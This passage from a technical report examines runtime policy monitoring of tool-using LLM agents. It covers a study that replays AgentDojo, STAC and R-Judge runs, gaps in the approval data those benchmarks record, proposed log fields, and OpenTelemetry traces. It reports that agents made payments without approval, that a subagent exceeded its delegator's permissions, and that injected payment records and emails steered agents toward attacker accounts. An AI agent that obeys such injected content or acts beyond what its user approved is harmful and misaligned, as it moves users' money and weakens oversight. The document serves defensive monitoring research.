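A schema can include a relation for approvals, but that relation will be empty if the recorded runs contain no approval data. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* measured how often public benchmarks record the fields that policies need and how much those fields improve a rule.

The study used recorded runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge rather than running agents itself. It translated the runs into events and passed the events to rule checkers such as MonPoly. Its main AgentDojo figures come from 6,899 runs of GPT-4o without a defense. After it excluded 96 runs with no usable tool calls, 123 ordinary runs and 6,680 attacked ones remained. According to AgentDojo's own labels, 1,931 of the attacks succeeded.

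Replaying recordings lets the study compare rules on the same behaviour. Replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, so an alarm on an ordinary run doesn't necessarily mean a failed task.

### What the recipient adds

For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the study hid most of the fields and then restored them step by step:

| What the rule can use | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
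|---|---|---|
| type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| + recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| + trusted origin of known recipients | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| + approvals | can't be evaluated | can't be evaluated |
| + times and states | can't be evaluated | can't be evaluated |

With only the type of action, the rule flags every money transfer. When the recipient is included, it no longer flags transfers to accounts found in earlier payment records. The third row matters only when an attacker plants text that looks like a payment record. The last two rows have no results because none of the 1,545 runs contained a timestamp or a call to an approval tool.

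The recipient column couldn't produce this improvement without rows from those earlier payment records. In Harrow's schema, that means both `payee_account` and `known_account`.

The sample has only 25 ordinary runs. The recipient condition reduced the number of runs with alarms from 11 to 6, but the 95% confidence intervals (26.7–62.9% and 11.5–43.4%) overlap. The study therefore pooled 700 ordinary banking runs from 28 sets of AgentDojo recordings, which cover different models and some defenses. The condition removed the alarm in 75 of these runs and added none, which gives a p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻²³.

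That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second rule is the first rule with an extra condition and so could never have added an alarm. The pooled runs also aren't independent, because different models worked on the same tasks. The effect size is more informative. The second rule removed 75 alarms from 700 runs, a drop of 10.7 percentage points, which is about half the 20-point drop for GPT-4o. Across the 22 models that AgentDojo ran without a defense, the median drop was 8 points.

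The study's rule about email recipients in office tasks had a smaller effect. Alarms on GPT-4o's ordinary runs fell from 15.2% to 10.9%, and detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

An attacked run counts as detected if the rule fires anywhere in it, even on a payment that the user requested. This probably inflates the 79.2% detection figure, since the same rule fires on 44.0% of ordinary runs. Inflation is less of a concern for the recipient rule. The planted payment records mentioned earlier switched off nearly all of its alarms, so the attacker's account must have caused those alarms.

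In the GPT-4o runs where the attack succeeded, at least one of the five generic rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases, rules fired only at that call in 17.7%, and none fired in 29.9%. The same caution applies to the early warnings, since some may have been about the user's own task.

### What the benchmarks leave out

The study also counted the runs or records that contain each field:

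| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| user confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| timestamps | none | none | none |
| state before and after a call | none | none | none |
| whether an action can be undone | none | none | none |

The figures for recipients somewhat overstate the gap, because a run that only reads a calendar has no recipient to record. The lack of approvals is more serious. If no run contains one, Harrow's payment rule finds no `cleared` rows and flags every payment based on the tool name alone.

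On such recordings, good and bad approval rules get the same score. A rule that accepts any earlier "yes" flags the same runs as one that requires the exact payee and amount. So does a rule that can never recognize an approval because a relation name is misspelled.

### Approvals need a user turn

The approvals aren't missing from AgentDojo because of careless logging. Every one of the 6,899 runs has exactly one user message, which states the task at the start. The agent then works until it finishes, so the user can never answer a proposal. (The "user confirmations" in 4.6% of runs therefore can't be replies to the agent.)

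To check whether approvals are simply hard to record, the study ran the same count on 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Its policies require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean number of user turns | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| tools for recording approval | 0 of 68 | not reported | 0 of 26 |
| runs with approval before the state-changing call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

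τ-bench has no approval tools either, but its users approve actions in their messages. In all 1,039 runs with an earlier approval, the user was answering an agent message that contained no tool call. The share ranged from 46.5% to 65.4% across two customer-service domains and two models.

Although STAC's users have several turns, a strict text pattern found approval language before the harmful step in only three of 483 chains. It found such language in 39 chains overall. The attacks work by inserting the harmful step without returning to the user.

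The τ-bench figure shows that recordings can contain approvals, but not that agents always asked for them. About 88.7% of the runs changed data, so roughly 700 changed data without an approval that the pattern recognized. The agent may have skipped the question in some of these runs, and the pattern may have missed the user's wording in others. Even where an approval was counted, it may not have been for the change that the agent then made.

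An `approval_id` column would therefore stay empty in AgentDojo however carefully someone logged the runs. It would also stay empty at Harrow if the program let the agent pay without asking, because there would be no employee's answer, m5, for a parser to extract. To fill the column, Harrow would have to change the program so that it pauses to ask before a payment.

τ-bench can't replace the attack benchmarks, because it has no attack labels. The study recommends building a benchmark with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's labelled attacks, which would finally make it possible to measure how well approval rules separate attacks from ordinary work.

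### The twelve proposed fields

The study proposes twelve fields for every event. For Harrow's payment, they might look like this:

```
timestamp      98
actor          invoice_agent
tool           send_money
action         pay
object         northwind_invoice
recipient      55-0192
source         o2
approval_id    m5
session_id     main
state_before   unpaid
state_after    paid
trust_domain   internal
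```

None of Harrow's relations contain the information in the two state fields. After a payment times out, `state_after` can show whether the money moved. The study describes all twelve fields as easy to record because the program has them when it calls a tool. That is optimistic for `state_after`, which doesn't exist until the call has taken effect, and the program may be unable to read an outside bank's state.

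Here is how the fields cope with the eight test violations:

| Violation | Grade with the twelve fields | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. payment without approval | direct, if the program fills in `approval_id` | the amount |
| 2. two state-changing calls in one turn | lost | a turn number |
| 3. untrusted influence on an email | machinery: comparing times, for one agent with its full history | dependency links |
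| 4. outside address in a recipient list | lost if the encoder keeps one address | list structure |
| 5. payment to an account no lookup returned | direct, if `source` reliably identifies the lookup | the values it returned |
| 6. disclosure of a confidential document | direct for a listed attachment, lost for body text | the text |
| 7. text seen only in an image | lost | content parts |
| 8. subagent exceeds its delegator's permissions | lost if several agents delegate | the starting call |

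The missing amount is surprising because the study also recommends that approvals name the exact payee and amount. `approval_id` can point to the employee's answer, but if the agent asks for approval to pay 1,840 euros and then pays 18,400, a rule has no amounts to compare. An encoder could put the amount into `object`, but then the rule would need a function to extract it.

Recipient lists are hard to encode because the twelve fields include no event identifier. If the encoder writes one row for finance and another for the ledger address, the single email c5 looks like two emails sent at the same moment, and a rule that limits the number of emails counts it twice. If the encoder stores both addresses in one string, the email stays in one row, but a rule needs an external function to read the string.

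One `source` field can't replace dependency links either. The email to finance depends on the employee's request, Northwind's email, the contact list, the subagent's summary and the payment receipt. With a single field, the encoder would have to choose one of these or put them all in one string. A separate `link` relation can hold one row for each dependency.

The study calls its schema minimal, and these fields would greatly improve benchmarks that record no times or approvals. To cover Harrow's violations, the schema would also need event and turn identifiers, and separate relations for arguments, content parts, dependency links and delegation.

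### OpenTelemetry's spans

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are already in use, but they were designed for monitoring and debugging programs. They describe each operation as a span, which is a record with a start time, an end time, an identifier and usually a parent span's identifier. A `chat` span covers one request to a model, an `execute_tool` span covers one tool execution, and an `invoke_agent` span covers one agent run.

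Suppose the program places the invoice agent's requests and tools directly under its agent span. An encoder could then write:

```
span(a1, none, invoke_agent).   agent(a1, invoice_agent).
span(t1, a1, execute_tool).     tool(t1, read_inbox).
span(k4, a1, chat).
span(t4, a1, execute_tool).     tool(t4, send_money).
begins(t4, 98).                 ends(t4, 99).
```

The other fields translate as follows, according to OpenTelemetry:

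| Field in the log | Relation | When programs should record it |
|---|---|---|
| tool name | `tool` | recommended |
| tool call identifier | key for joining calls and outputs | recommended if available |
| error type | `failed` | required if the operation ended in an error |
| tool arguments | `payee_account`, `recipient` and so on | only if someone opts in |
| tool result | `output` | only if someone opts in |
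| messages sent to the model | `shown` | only if someone opts in |
| messages from the model | `message`, `in_message` | only if someone opts in |

With the default settings, Harrow gets the tool names, times, errors and nesting, but no amounts, addresses or user messages. It could still detect two state-changing calls in one turn by looking for two tool spans with no `chat` span between them. It couldn't detect an unapproved payment, an outside recipient, an unlisted account or a leaked document.

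Traces can also omit refused calls. A call that FORGE blocks never runs, so it may leave no `execute_tool` span. The agent's request would then appear only in the model's messages, which are not recorded by default.

Opting in fixes most of this, but the recorded messages may differ from what the model received. The conventions let developers install code that uploads content to separate storage. That code may also modify the messages, in which case the program should record the modified version. If Harrow's code removes a sentence before storage, the `shown` rows won't match the message the model received.

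Many monitoring systems also keep only a sample of their spans to save space. This does little harm to measurements of average delay, but a policy check treats every dropped call as one that never happened. Harrow should turn sampling off for any log it uses to check policies.

### What a parent span records

A parent span shows which operation contained another. In the invoice run, the agent span a1 is the parent of both t1, which reads the inbox, and t5, which emails finance:

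```
span(t1, a1, execute_tool).
span(t5, a1, execute_tool).
```

A rule that follows parents from t5 stops at a1, so it never finds Northwind's email. A rule that counts every span under the same parent as an influence would connect t1 to t5, but it would also wrongly connect t5 to t1, since the agent had already read the inbox when it sent the email to finance.

Times would remove the backwards connection, but they still wouldn't show what input the model received. Suppose that in one run the program includes Northwind's email in the final request, and in another it deletes the email from the history before sending that request. Both runs can have the same spans with the same parents and times. Only the recorded messages distinguish the two runs, and recording messages is optional.

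Nesting works much better for delegation. If the subagent's span sits under the call that started it, the log contains most of what the `run` relation needs:

```
span(t3, a1, execute_tool).     tool(t3, run_subagent).
span(a2, t3, invoke_agent).     agent(a2, scan_checker).
span(t6, a2, execute_tool).     tool(t6, edit_contacts).

within(S, P) :- span(S, P, _).
within(S, A) :- span(S, P, _), within(P, A).

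violation(S) :-
    tool(S, T), within(S, R), agent(R, A), not role_may(A, T).
```

The last rule checks the tool against the role of the agent that called it and the roles of all agents above that one. It catches the subagent's change to the contact list because the invoice agent, a1, may not use `edit_contacts`. This works only if the program passes the parent's identifier to the subagent. Otherwise the subagent, a2, looks like an independent run, and the rule checks only its own role.

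The conventions also distinguish agents on remote services from agents inside the same program. OpenTelemetry recommends the span kind `CLIENT` for the former and allows `INTERNAL` for the latter. An encoder can use this to spot missing traces from other companies:

```
has_child(A) :- span(_, A, _).
no_trace(A) :-
    span(A, _, invoke_agent), kind(A, client), not has_child(A).
```

This rule finds only traces that are missing entirely. It does not flag a remote service that sends back a single span, even if the service leaves out every tool call.

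OpenTelemetry's published attribute list, *Gen AI*, has no field for approval, trust or influence. Harrow can add its own attributes for these, but other companies' logs won't contain them.

### Conflicting reports about the standard

Reports disagree on whether the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are finished. Business Tech Navigator reported in June 2026 that an OpenTelemetry working group had released a stable version. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) says the project only moved them to a separate repository that month. Wang writes that the new repository still labelled them "Development" in August and had no official release as of August 21.

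OpenTelemetry's own pages support Wang's account. *Moved* confirms the new repository, and the attribute list marks every current generative-AI attribute as moved but calls none of them stable. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a November blog post from OpenTelemetry, describes agents that help add the conventions to other software, but its summary doesn't mention a stable version. None of these pages confirms the June report, so it's safest to treat the conventions as unfinished.

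Some of the confusion may come from the status of OpenTelemetry itself. In May, CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) declared the project as a whole ready for widespread production use, but that doesn't make each of its conventions stable.

The status matters to an encoder because field names can still change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganized the chat history, according to Greptime (2026). Programs that already used version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep their old format until someone switches them over. Two of Harrow's programs could therefore follow OpenTelemetry's instructions and still produce different field names. An encoder should record each log's version and stop if it doesn't support that version.

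OpenTelemetry's documentation contains small inconsistencies. The Python code puts a tool's output in a field called `response`, while an example in the conventions calls it `result`. In the same example, the call's identifier starts with "call_", but the matching output's identifier has an extra space at the start. The space is presumably a typo, but an encoder that copied both identifiers exactly would fail to match the output to its call.
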